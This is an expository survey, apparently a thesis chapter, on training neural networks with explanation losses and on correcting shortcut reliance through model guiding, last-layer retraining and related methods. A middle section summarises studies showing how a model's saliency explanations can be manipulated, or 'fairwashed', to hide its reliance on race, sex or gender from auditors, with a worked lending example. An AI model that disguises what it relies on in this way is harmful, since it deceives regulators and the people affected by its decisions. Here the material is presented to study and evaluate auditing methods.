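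For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) leaves out the expert. The software hides random words in a sentence and records how a large language model's probability for the right answer changes. From many trials, it estimates a score for each word, and a smaller language model then learns to match both the scores and the labels. The large model is given the full list of possible answers, which helps it pick out words that distinguish similar answers. In a request to check an alarm, for example, "check" matters more than "alarm", because "alarm" also appears in requests to set one. This saves all the annotation work, but for a loan decision it would replace the officer's judgement with whatever the large model has learned about credit.

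### Describing the shape of an effect

With a mask, an expert can only mark whether a feature should count. With tabular data, experts often know more, such as how an outcome should change as a feature increases. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) lets the expert specify the shape of that relationship.

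Partial dependence is a model's average output when one feature has a fixed value v and the other features keep the values they have in the data:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(v,\;x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

One of their tasks was to predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. To find the partial dependence at 28 days, the software sets the age of every sample to 28, leaves the ingredients alone and averages the predictions. If three samples get 30, 40 and 50, the result is 40. The explanation loss is the average squared gap between this curve and the expert's curve h:

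$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\mathrm{PD}(v_j)-h(v_j)\big)^2$$

For concrete, h was φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁, so each doubling of the age adds the same amount of strength. The expert doesn't need to know the two constants, because the software estimates them during training by alternating between updating the network and fitting the curve.

The constraint reduced errors with 25 or 50 training samples, but with 100 the ordinary network did just as well. The benefit was much larger when the researchers trained the networks on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. Ordinary networks did badly on this test, while constrained ones did almost as well as if they had been trained on all ages. The benefit was reliable only when the software checked the curve at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, rather than just at ages in the training data. A second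 task, predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity, gave similar results.

The annotation is one formula for the whole task, so the expert doesn't have to annotate each example. The formula can also express things that model guiding's scores of −1, 0 and 1 can't. For example, a loan officer could say that limits should rise with income and then level off. According to Claes and colleagues, the formula only has to be roughly right.

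But constraining an average is weak protection against unfair treatment. Suppose a rich postcode raises the limit by 1,000 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 1,000 for the other half. The postcode's curve is flat, which would satisfy an officer who asked for a flat curve. Claes and colleagues note that such opposite effects can cancel out in partial dependence, and propose, as future work, applying the constraint to curves for individual examples.

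### Which of these methods correct a trained network?

Unlike model guiding, most explanation losses act before the network has learned the task.

| Work | What a person supplies | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Mask of irrelevant features | Untrained network |
| Rieger and colleagues | Target for a group of features | For skin lesions, a general image network with its early layers frozen |
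| Rao and colleagues | Box around the object | General image network, while it learns the task |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Marked errors in explanations | In the plant study, the faulty network's initial values |
| Koebler and colleagues | Description of each class | Network already trained for the task |
| Claes and colleagues | Shape of a feature's average effect | Untrained network |

A general image network has learned to recognise everyday objects but has not yet seen a skin lesion, so the penalty prevents it from learning a shortcut. In the plant study, the "corrected" network was a second network, trained from the same starting values as the first. The system by Koebler and colleagues is the closest to model guiding, because it updates a network that already relies on a shortcut. It also shows that the penalty by Ross and colleagues can be used on such a network, although unlearning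 a shortcut may need different settings from avoiding one.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, also start from a trained network, but use no explanation loss. They need a picture with the misleading feature and a cleaned copy without it. Attribution serves only to find the layer most responsible for the difference between the network's two outputs. The software then edits that layer's weights W:

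$$W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

Here k is the layer's input from the tagged picture, and C summarises the inputs the layer normally receives. The software chooses Λ so that the layer produces the same output for the tagged picture as for the clean one. Multiplying by C⁻¹ limits the effect on other inputs, so the network should keep most of what it has learned.

Yang and colleagues report that a single cleaned picture can be enough. Their argument that the edit does little damage assumes the network was trained on both clean and tagged pictures, which would not be true at a hospital that tags every X-ray. Someone also has to make the clean copy, which is simple for a tag in the corner of an X-ray but much harder for a credit report in which the address, the employer and the name of the bank branch are all clues to the postcode.

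## Does matching the expert's importances change what the network relies on?

An explanation loss measures only the network's explanation, so training can lower the loss by changing the explanation while the network keeps using the feature the expert rejected.

The five loan applicants from the earlier example show how this can happen. Write p for the postcode, with 1 for rich and −1 for poor. All five labels equal p, so a network could reproduce them with a function that ignores income:

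$$f(p)=\frac{3p-p^3}{2},\qquad \frac{df}{dp}=\frac{3}{2}\left(1-p^2\right)$$

The output is 1 at p = 1 and −1 at p = −1, and the gradient is zero at both points. If the expert marks the postcode as irrelevant, a penalty on the squared gradient is already zero for every applicant, however large λ is. Yet moving an applicant from a rich postcode to a poor one changes the output from 1 to −1. All of that change happens between the data points, where the penalty does not apply. A deep network can behave this way, but a linear model can't because its gradient is the same everywhere.

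### Changing the explanation and keeping the predictions

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately changed the explanations of trained image networks. They fine-tuned the networks with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the saliency map, which had the form of an explanation loss but used a false explanation as its target. One target put all the importance at the edge of the picture, wherever the object was. This succeeded on 27 to 97 percent of test pictures, depending on the network and the explanation method, while accuracy typically fell by only about 2 percentage points.

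They also checked whether one manipulated network had changed its behaviour, by disturbing the pixels of each picture in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction weakened. When the pixels were ordered by the original network's map, both networks responded almost identically, so the manipulated one still relied on much the same pixels. The pixels ranked highest by the manipulated network's own map mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

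Another of their networks predicted people's incomes, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After fine-tuning, the explanations no longer did, and the accuracy was essentially the same. Heo and colleagues present this as a trick a developer might play on a regulator. But an honest expert who marked race and sex as irrelevant would add almost the same penalty, so we can't tell from a low explanation loss whether the network has stopped relying on race and sex or whether only its explanations have changed.

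Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the data and a gradient map close to any chosen target. This is possible because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. If the data vary in d directions and the input has D numbers, training determines the network's slope only in those d directions, while a gradient map depends on all D. With gradients scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, which is about 0.026 for pictures with 784 pixels that vary in 20 directions.

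Their lending example needs no deep network. A bank's classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a single decision. Adding it 1,000 times changes the weights for gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to

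$$(0.9,\; 0.1,\; 0)+1000\,(0,\; 0.4,\; -1)=(0.9,\; 400.1,\; -1000)$$

Gender affects decisions exactly as before, but it now looks negligible. For an applicant with an income of 1, income contributes 400.1 and taxes contribute −400, which add up to only 0.1.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which the data vary. The original classifier and a version altered to disguise what it relies on then get the same explanation. For images, those directions must be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one dataset of small photographs.

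In both studies the researchers set out to deceive, so the results show that a network can satisfy an explanation loss without changing what it relies on, but they don't show that this usually happens.

### Do better explanations come with better predictions?

If explanation losses work as intended, networks whose attributions move to the right place should also do better when the shortcut stops working. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90 percent of the enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in testing 90 percent came from the other. For the second task, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

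The masks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas, and the mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The table shows AUROC on the test set and the overlap between the mask and the most highlighted pixels. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
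| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matching activations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask (a gradient penalty) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The paper's own method, "matching activations", penalises differences between the network's internal activations for a picture and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. On pneumonia it gave the best predictions, although its overlap was slightly below that of ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On simple artificial pictures with a planted shortcut, however, overlap and AUROC rose together.

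Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of the errors may not be confined to one part of the image. X-rays from two hospitals can differ across the whole picture, including the area inside the mask, and no mask can separate these differences from the disease. The overlap scores also depend on attribution maps, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the maps. The researchers caution that their samples were small and that their training and test data differed greatly.

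*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found a more awkward problem with HINT and SCR, two methods for visual question answering (VQA). In VQA, a network answers questions about a picture, and it often guesses from the question alone. The VQA-CP benchmark penalises such guessing by giving each type of question different common answers in training and testing. HINT and SCR had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by training networks to be more sensitive to the regions that people considered relevant.

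Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with useless annotations. HINT raised test accuracy from 40.1 to 48.2 percent with the human annotations, to 48.0 percent with annotations that highlighted the irrelevant regions, and to 48.1 percent with random ones. The results for SCR, in the same order, were 49.1, 49.2 and 49.1 percent. The differences between the kinds of annotation were not statistically significant.

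Their explanation is that any interference with training weakens the network's bias towards common answers. With HINT, accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. On a benchmark where the same answers are common in training and test, the human annotations reduced test accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. They also replaced the annotations with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The network reached 48.9 percent on VQA-CP when this penalty was applied to 1 percent of the training data.

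Networks trained with the human annotations relied on relevant regions more often than networks trained with useless annotations. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) reports a similar result for text, where randomly corrupted written explanations helped about as much as real ones.

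Two replies concern visual question answering. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks work from a processed version of the picture, which often lacks the annotated object. If a banana is missing from the network's input, training the network to rely on it can't help. After correcting for this, they found that the methods could be much more effective.

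Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined an explanation loss with training on altered pictures, such as ones containing only the relevant regions. This raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points on test questions that differed from the training ones, and random annotations did not produce the gain. They also found that answers were more accurate when the explanation both matched the human annotation and reflected the network's reasoning, but that a match alone did not help.

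In the newest comparison, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the parts of that mixture separately on their clothing pictures, using two losses that act on the attributions and two that act on the training pictures. The attribution losses raised the share of attribution falling on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. All these gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on the same test.

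The garment-only copies worked best against coloured squares and misleading backgrounds, which a mask can remove. They helped less against a tint over the whole picture, because the tint also covers the garment.

### Penalising what happens between the data points

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, address the weakness in the postcode function. They trained a small network with a gradient penalty on points with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The class boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature at the training points, but it curved between them. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary by making the whole function smoother. They also prove, for a simpler kind of model, that zero gradients at the data points remove dependence on the irrelevant feature elsewhere only if the function is very smooth.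 Forcing a network to be that smooth can also weaken its response to the features it should use.

Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_i+\epsilon\odot m_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here m is the expert's mask of irrelevant features, κ is the largest change allowed, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the postcode example, suppose κ is 2 and an applicant has a rich postcode and a label of 1. Moving the applicant to a poor postcode changes the output to −1 and raises the squared error from 0 to 4. The penalty is therefore at least 4, whereas the gradient penalty was 0.

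Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical, so they tried three approximations. One averages over random changes, and another searches for a harmful change by following the gradient of the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, calculates limits on the output for all permitted changes at once, much as AuditAI does. Its limits are reliable but loose, and it suits only small networks.

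The table gives worst-group accuracy for the version that searches for harmful changes, alone and combined with the gradient penalty.

| Task | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Perturbations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits next to a misleading coloured half | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| Diseased leaves | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

Training with perturbations alone worked poorly on the digits because half of every picture was irrelevant. Heo and colleagues explain the difficulty with a linear model in which D irrelevant features each predict the label exactly and one relevant feature predicts it with noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature and 0.1 if there are 90. The random changes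 to 90 features largely cancel out, so the features' average still predicts the label well. A hospital tag covers many pixels, so it could still predict the label despite random changes for the same reason.

The digits also show that a network can have a good explanation and still behave badly. The typical gradient on the misleading half was 0.0023 after training with the gradient penalty and 6.7 after training with interval bounds. Yet both networks got fewer than half of the worst group right (46.2 and 47.6 percent). The gradient penalty had also weakened the response to the digit itself.

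For skin lesions, the combined method raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9 to 69.6 percent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 70.4 percent. Worst-group accuracy does not reflect this drop. A clinic might reasonably prefer the uncorrected network, or at least a different threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole neighbourhood of each training example. Their explanation loss is

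$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

which is the largest gradient on the irrelevant features after any change to those features of size up to ε. For the postcode function at p = 1, with ε = 0.5, the software would check every postcode value from 0.5 to 1.5. The largest gradient is 1.875, at p = 1.5, so the function no longer escapes the penalty. As before, the maximum has to be approximated by random sampling, a gradient search or interval bounds.

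On three tasks, the interval version had higher worst-group accuracy than Heo and colleagues' combination of interval bounds and a gradient penalty: 94.7 against 88.1 percent on digits with a decoy patch, 78.1 against 70.1 on skin pictures with such a patch, and 82.3 against 76.0 on leaves. On real skin lesions, random sampling did best, with 78.2 against 70.9. Some of these figures vary a lot between runs. For example, the interval version's result on the skin pictures with a patch has a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

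One test started from a pretrained image network, as one would when correcting an existing model. On a small set of ordinary photographs, the gradient-search version kept accuracy at 99.1 percent, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. A score for relying on the object instead of its surroundings rose from 48.5 to 68.5. That score comes from adding noise to each region and observing how the output changes, so it measures the network's behaviour and not just its explanation.

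They also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging a mask did the most harm, because it then covered features the network should use, while shrinking it made little difference. They advise putting annotation quality before quantity, which suits a small audit set.

Neither remedy solves the problem completely, because the result depends on the size of the input changes used in training. With ε = 0.5, a network's output could be flat from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, but jump in between. The network would still treat rich and poor postcodes differently, without any penalty. The permitted changes have to be large enough to turn one postcode into the other, or to erase a tag.

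### How much of this applies to model guiding?

Because a carved network's final layer is linear, raising concept j's score by Δ while holding the others fixed changes the output by θ_jΔ, whatever the size of Δ. The weights therefore give each score's exact effect on the output, not an estimate of it. If the update sets the postcode's weight to zero, the postcode score has no effect on the output for any input, including those between the data points.

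This is an advantage over penalising a deep network's gradients, but it holds only for the concept scores, and an expert cares about the applicant's actual postcode. In the carving example, a move to another postcode leaked into the income score and added 200 to the credit limit. Suppose the expert asks for income to count more, and the update raises its weight from 0.4 to 1. The same move then adds 500. The importances now match the expert's annotations better, but the network relies more on the postcode.

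An update that refits only the concept weights leaves the encoder unchanged. It therefore can't add hidden postcode information to the income score, as training the whole network against an explanation loss might, or remove any that is already there.

The weights can also be misleading when two concepts have nearly the same scores. Suppose the bank's library contains both the postcode and the average house price in the area, and the network's scores for the two always rise and fall together. Moving all the weight from the postcode to house prices would satisfy an expert who scored the postcode 0 and house prices +1, but applicants would get the same limits as before. A developer can look for such near-duplicates by checking the correlations between concept scores before the update.

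*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) studies penalties that steer a model from a shortcut towards known concepts. The penalties worked in linear models when the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts, but not in neural networks. They also failed when the shortcut was strongly correlated with unknown concepts. These results support the choice of a linear final layer but make an incomplete concept library more worrying.

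Adebayo's worst-group results are better evidence than matching importances would be that what the network relies on has changed. A change in the explanation alone can't raise accuracy on images of water birds against land backgrounds.

### Testing for a real change

The most direct test is the one suggested earlier in the style of CheckList, which changes only the postcode on held-out applications. If each of m applicants gets a postcode from a different kind of area, the average change in the prediction is

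$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|f(x_i^{\text{swapped}})-f(x_i)\right|$$

For the postcode function at the start of this section, the result is 2, although the gradient is zero for every applicant. If the average change in the credit limit were 2,000 before guiding and 100 afterwards, the correction would have removed most of the reliance. Taking absolute values prevents opposite effects from cancelling out, as they can in partial dependence.

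The swap also has to cover indirect clues to the postcode, such as the bank branch. With images, the edit itself can be a problem, because a black rectangle over a hospital tag is unlike anything in the training data. It is safer to both remove tags from X-rays that have them and add tags to X-rays that don't. Adebayo used the second check to confirm the planted faults in the bone-age networks, and counting switched answers the same way before and after guiding would show how much the update had changed.

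Dembinsky and colleagues separate the two sources of evidence instead. They show the network pictures with only the object and pictures with only the shortcut, and subtract the accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A network that is right 80 percent of the time from the garment alone and 30 percent from the coloured square alone scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A negative score means the network is right more often from the shortcut alone than from the garment alone. This test, like a mask, is hard to apply when the shortcut is a blur or a tint.

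A developer can test whether the expert's knowledge made the difference by repeating the correction with useless annotations, as Shrestha and colleagues did. For model guiding, which the thesis tested only as a whole, the developer would shuffle the importance scores among the concepts and leave the labels and concept values unchanged. If worst-group accuracy still rose as much, the gain would have come from carving or from the audit labels. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a large drop suggests that the correction works by disrupting training.

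These checks still don't replace testing on data from a new source. Ying and colleagues measured how well networks answered from the relevant regions alone, how unsure they were without those regions, and how little they reacted to changes elsewhere in the picture. None of these measures predicted accuracy on different data any better than ordinary test accuracy. Even after confirming that its network ignores the tag, a hospital would still need labelled X-rays from other hospitals to know how well the network works there.

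## How does guiding compare with retraining and fine-tuning?

A hospital that has paid a radiologist to annotate an audit set has simpler options than guiding. It could add the X-rays to the training data and retrain the network, fine-tune the network on the audit labels, or refit only the final layer. Adebayo tested none of these, so the comparison has to draw on other work.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | How it can fail |
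|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A corrected training set | Every parameter | Faults that nobody found stay in the data |
| Fine-tuning on the audit set | Audit labels | Usually every parameter | The network memorises the audit examples or forgets what it knew |
| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label | The final linear layer | The network's internal features mix the shortcut with the real signal |
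| Model guiding | Audit labels, concept values, importance scores and the training set | Training labels and concept weights | The concept library is incomplete, or the update relabels correct examples |

### Retraining on corrected data

Full retraining works well when someone can correct the data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background matched the bird 95 percent of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent. They then replaced just enough backgrounds to break the link between bird and background and trained another network, which reached 91.9 percent.

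Replacing backgrounds is easy when the pictures are composites, but masking thousands of hospital tags or removing every clue to the postcode from a bank's credit reports would be much harder.

Adding the audit set to the training data takes much less work. The developer could give the audit set the same total weight as the training set, as guiding does, so that even a small audit set has an effect. This would be a useful method to test against guiding, because it needs no concepts, importance scores or label changes.

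Full retraining can also change what the network's internal features respond to. Image networks often recognise objects by texture instead of shape. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, an ordinary network followed the shape 21.4 percent of the time on pictures where the two conflict. Training from scratch on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 81.4 percent, while refitting only the last layer on the same pictures raised it to 34.0 percent.

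Both corrections lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.0 percent for the original network to 60.3 percent after full training on the altered pictures and 65.1 percent after refitting the last layer. Refitting on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures kept accuracy at 74.5 percent, and the network still followed the shape 30.6 percent of the time.

### Fine-tuning on the audit labels

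That loss of accuracy is a form of forgetting, which is also a risk when a developer fine-tunes a network only on audit examples. The other main risk is overfitting, since a network as large as ResNet-50 could memorise 150 labels without learning anything new about bones. Guiding partly protects against both because its objective includes the training loss and it refits only a few concept weights.

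Kirichenko and colleagues took a general image network that had not yet learned the Waterbirds task and fine-tuned all of it on a small set of Waterbirds pictures with equal numbers from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3 percent. Their main method, which trains a network on the full training set and then refits only its last layer on the small set, reached 92.9 percent. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, fine-tuning the whole network reached 84.4 percent and the main method reached 88.3 percent.

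In another test, they took networks trained on the full data and retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on the small balanced set.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

Neither test quite matches the hospital's situation, because the hospital would adjust the faulty network's existing parameters, which should do less damage than resetting them.

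The DeepFuse experiment described earlier comes closer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new photographs produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the developers' markings added only about 4 points.

### Last-layer retraining, the closest rival

After carving, model guiding keeps the encoder fixed and refits a final linear layer. Last-layer retraining also does this, but without concepts, which makes it the fairest rival. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting:

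1. Train the network on the full training set as usual.
2. Collect a small set of held-out examples, and label the group of each one, such as "water bird on land".
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the embeddings of this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

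With m balanced examples, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(w\cdot g(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where g is the encoder and the second term sets many weights to zero. In Waterbirds, the smallest groups in the held-out set have 133 pictures, so the balanced set has 532. That is far fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the embedding, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7 percent instead of 92.9.

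The method relies on the encoder having learned the right features, even when the final layer gives them too little weight. To test this, the researchers ran their faulty Waterbirds network on images of the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. Even a network trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds reached 94 percent on the grey-background images, compared with 38.4 percent on the originals.

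The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Task | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
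| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Guiding reached 93.1 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9 percent for last-layer retraining. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments and guiding used at most 150 audit examples. Still, guiding's 3.9-point lead over group DRO in the thesis is less impressive given that last-layer retraining, a much simpler method, does about as well.

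Waterbirds may also be unusually easy to repair. A general image network never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7 percent after the researchers fitted a last layer to the balanced set. A network they trained on Waterbirds without starting from general image features reached only 53.9 percent after they refitted its last layer. General features may be less useful for hand X-rays, so the bone-age task would be a more informative test.

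### The same audit set, with and without concepts

The lending example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the bank finds four new applicants, one for each combination of high or low income and rich or poor postcode. The loan officer gives high limits to the two with high incomes. A least-squares fit to these four gives income a weight of 1 and postcode a weight of 0. The officer provides no importance scores, and the bank doesn't change any training labels.

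Last-layer retraining would fail with only the one audit applicant from the earlier example, who had a high income and a poor postcode, because any weights would fit as long as income's weight exceeded the postcode's by 1. Guiding reached the weights (1, 0) from that one applicant because it also used the five training examples, though it had to change the fifth applicant's label.

Guiding may have an advantage when the audit set is very small, because fitting four concept weights to 25 examples is much less likely to overfit than fitting 2,048 last-layer weights. However, last-layer retraining avoids the accuracy lost in carving and can use information that no one listed as a concept.

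Last-layer retraining also requires someone who knows the shortcut well enough to label the groups, while guiding requires only someone who knows which features should matter. This difference is smaller in practice, because guiding's audit set also has to include examples where the shortcut fails.

Last-layer retraining doesn't identify which training labels are wrong. It only stops them from affecting the final layer directly, so a hospital that wants to clean its records would still need guiding or DUTI. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that developers could also use saliency maps or image masks to control what the last layer relies on. Guiding's importance scores do something similar for named concepts.

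### Where last-layer retraining falls short

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Only benign lesions had coloured patches next to them, so they pasted patches onto some photographs of malignant lesions to create the missing group. The balanced set had 60 pictures from each group.

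| Group | Before (% correct) | After (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |

The reported rise in worst-group accuracy, from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, is for the group where the original network did worst. After the correction, benign lesions without a patch had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7 percent. Accuracy rose in both malignant groups and fell in both benign ones, which suggests that the network had partly just become more likely to call a lesion malignant. The training data had more than seven benign lesions for every malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers of each. A clinic could get some of the same effect by lowering the threshold for a malignant diagnosis.

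Le and colleagues also looked at what individual numbers in the embedding responded to. Some responded mainly to the patch, and the new layer gave these a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one, and the new layer kept some of these. This evidence comes from activation maps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate. If the maps are accurate, guiding has the same problem, because carving builds its concept scores from the same embedding.

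The encoder can also lose useful information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A developer using carving could similarly look for concept directions in earlier layers.

### Is it the method or the balance of the data?

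Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting the last layer had sometimes helped even when the held-out data was unbalanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit. They also gave the held-out examples to the ordinarily trained networks to keep the comparison fair.

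Refitting helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It never clearly beat ordinary training on the usual, unbalanced versions of the benchmarks. At the same balance, the two approaches gave similar results, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the balance of the data, not from training in two stages.

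Similarly, if Adebayo's Waterbirds audit set had many water birds on land, its labels alone could have caused much of guiding's improvement. The thesis doesn't report how many audit examples came from each group. Refitting the last layer on the same audit labels would show how much the concepts and importance scores added.

Equally sized groups are not always best, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work that found this task needs more examples from the majority groups. A radiologist choosing audit X-rays therefore can't be sure of the best balance in advance.

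### A bilevel update without feature annotations

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combines last-layer retraining with a bilevel update like guiding's. Both methods alter training data so that a model refitted to it does well on chosen examples. Guiding alters labels, while HSFM alters the embeddings of a small sample of training examples and keeps their labels.

The software first selects the held-out examples with the highest loss in each class. Call this hard set Q, and the adjustable embeddings H. The update solves

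$$\min_{H}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\ell\big(\theta'(H)\cdot g(x),\,y\big)$$

where θ′(H) is the final layer after a few training steps on H. The software differentiates back through those steps, as in the unrolling method described earlier, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the loss. It then updates the final layer and selects a new hard set.

On Waterbirds, HSFM reached 93.1 percent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.3 percent for last-layer retraining. On CelebA, the figures were 89.2 and 88.3 percent. The lead was larger on MetaShift, where HSFM reached 77.2 percent and last-layer retraining reached 72.8 percent. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog pictures with only 81 held-out examples.

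HSFM gets the same Waterbirds score as guiding, without concepts or importance scores. It used group labels only to choose its settings, but it could draw its hard examples from 1,199 held-out pictures, several times as many as in guiding's largest audit set. The MetaShift result suggests that HSFM can also work with fewer pictures.

However, an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong rather than because it breaks a shortcut, and HSFM would then train the network to reproduce the mistake. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels. An expert who has checked every audit example offers better protection against such errors. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the fixed encoder having informative features.

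### Does advice about features beat more labels?

An expert who scores importances could label more examples instead. With four concepts, only one of the ten entries for each audit example is the label, so the same effort could produce up to ten times as many labels. The real number is probably lower, because diagnosing an X-ray takes longer than entering a score, but guiding still needs to improve the network enough to justify the extra work.

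*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) directly compares advice about features with extra labels. The system explains a prediction by showing the features that influenced it, and the user marks a feature as counting for or against the class. The system then finds or creates examples with that feature, labels them according to the advice, and retrains the model. Suppose a skateboard detector mistakes a skier for a skateboarder. The user marks the skis as evidence against "skateboard", and the system adds similar pictures labeled "not skateboard".

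The first experiment used 20 such detectors. Each began with two labelled pictures, one with the object and one without. The researchers then either added two more labelled pictures or gave advice about the original two. Over 2,000 runs, advice raised accuracy by an average of 9.33 percentage points, and the extra labelled pictures raised it by 8.21. Advice did better for 16 of the 20 detectors.

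The difference is statistically significant but small, and the setup of the comparison favoured advice. The researchers chose the strength of the advice and the number of added pictures using 800 labelled pictures per detector, which someone with two labelled pictures would not have. They also simulated the advice from existing outlines of the objects, so it contained no human mistakes.

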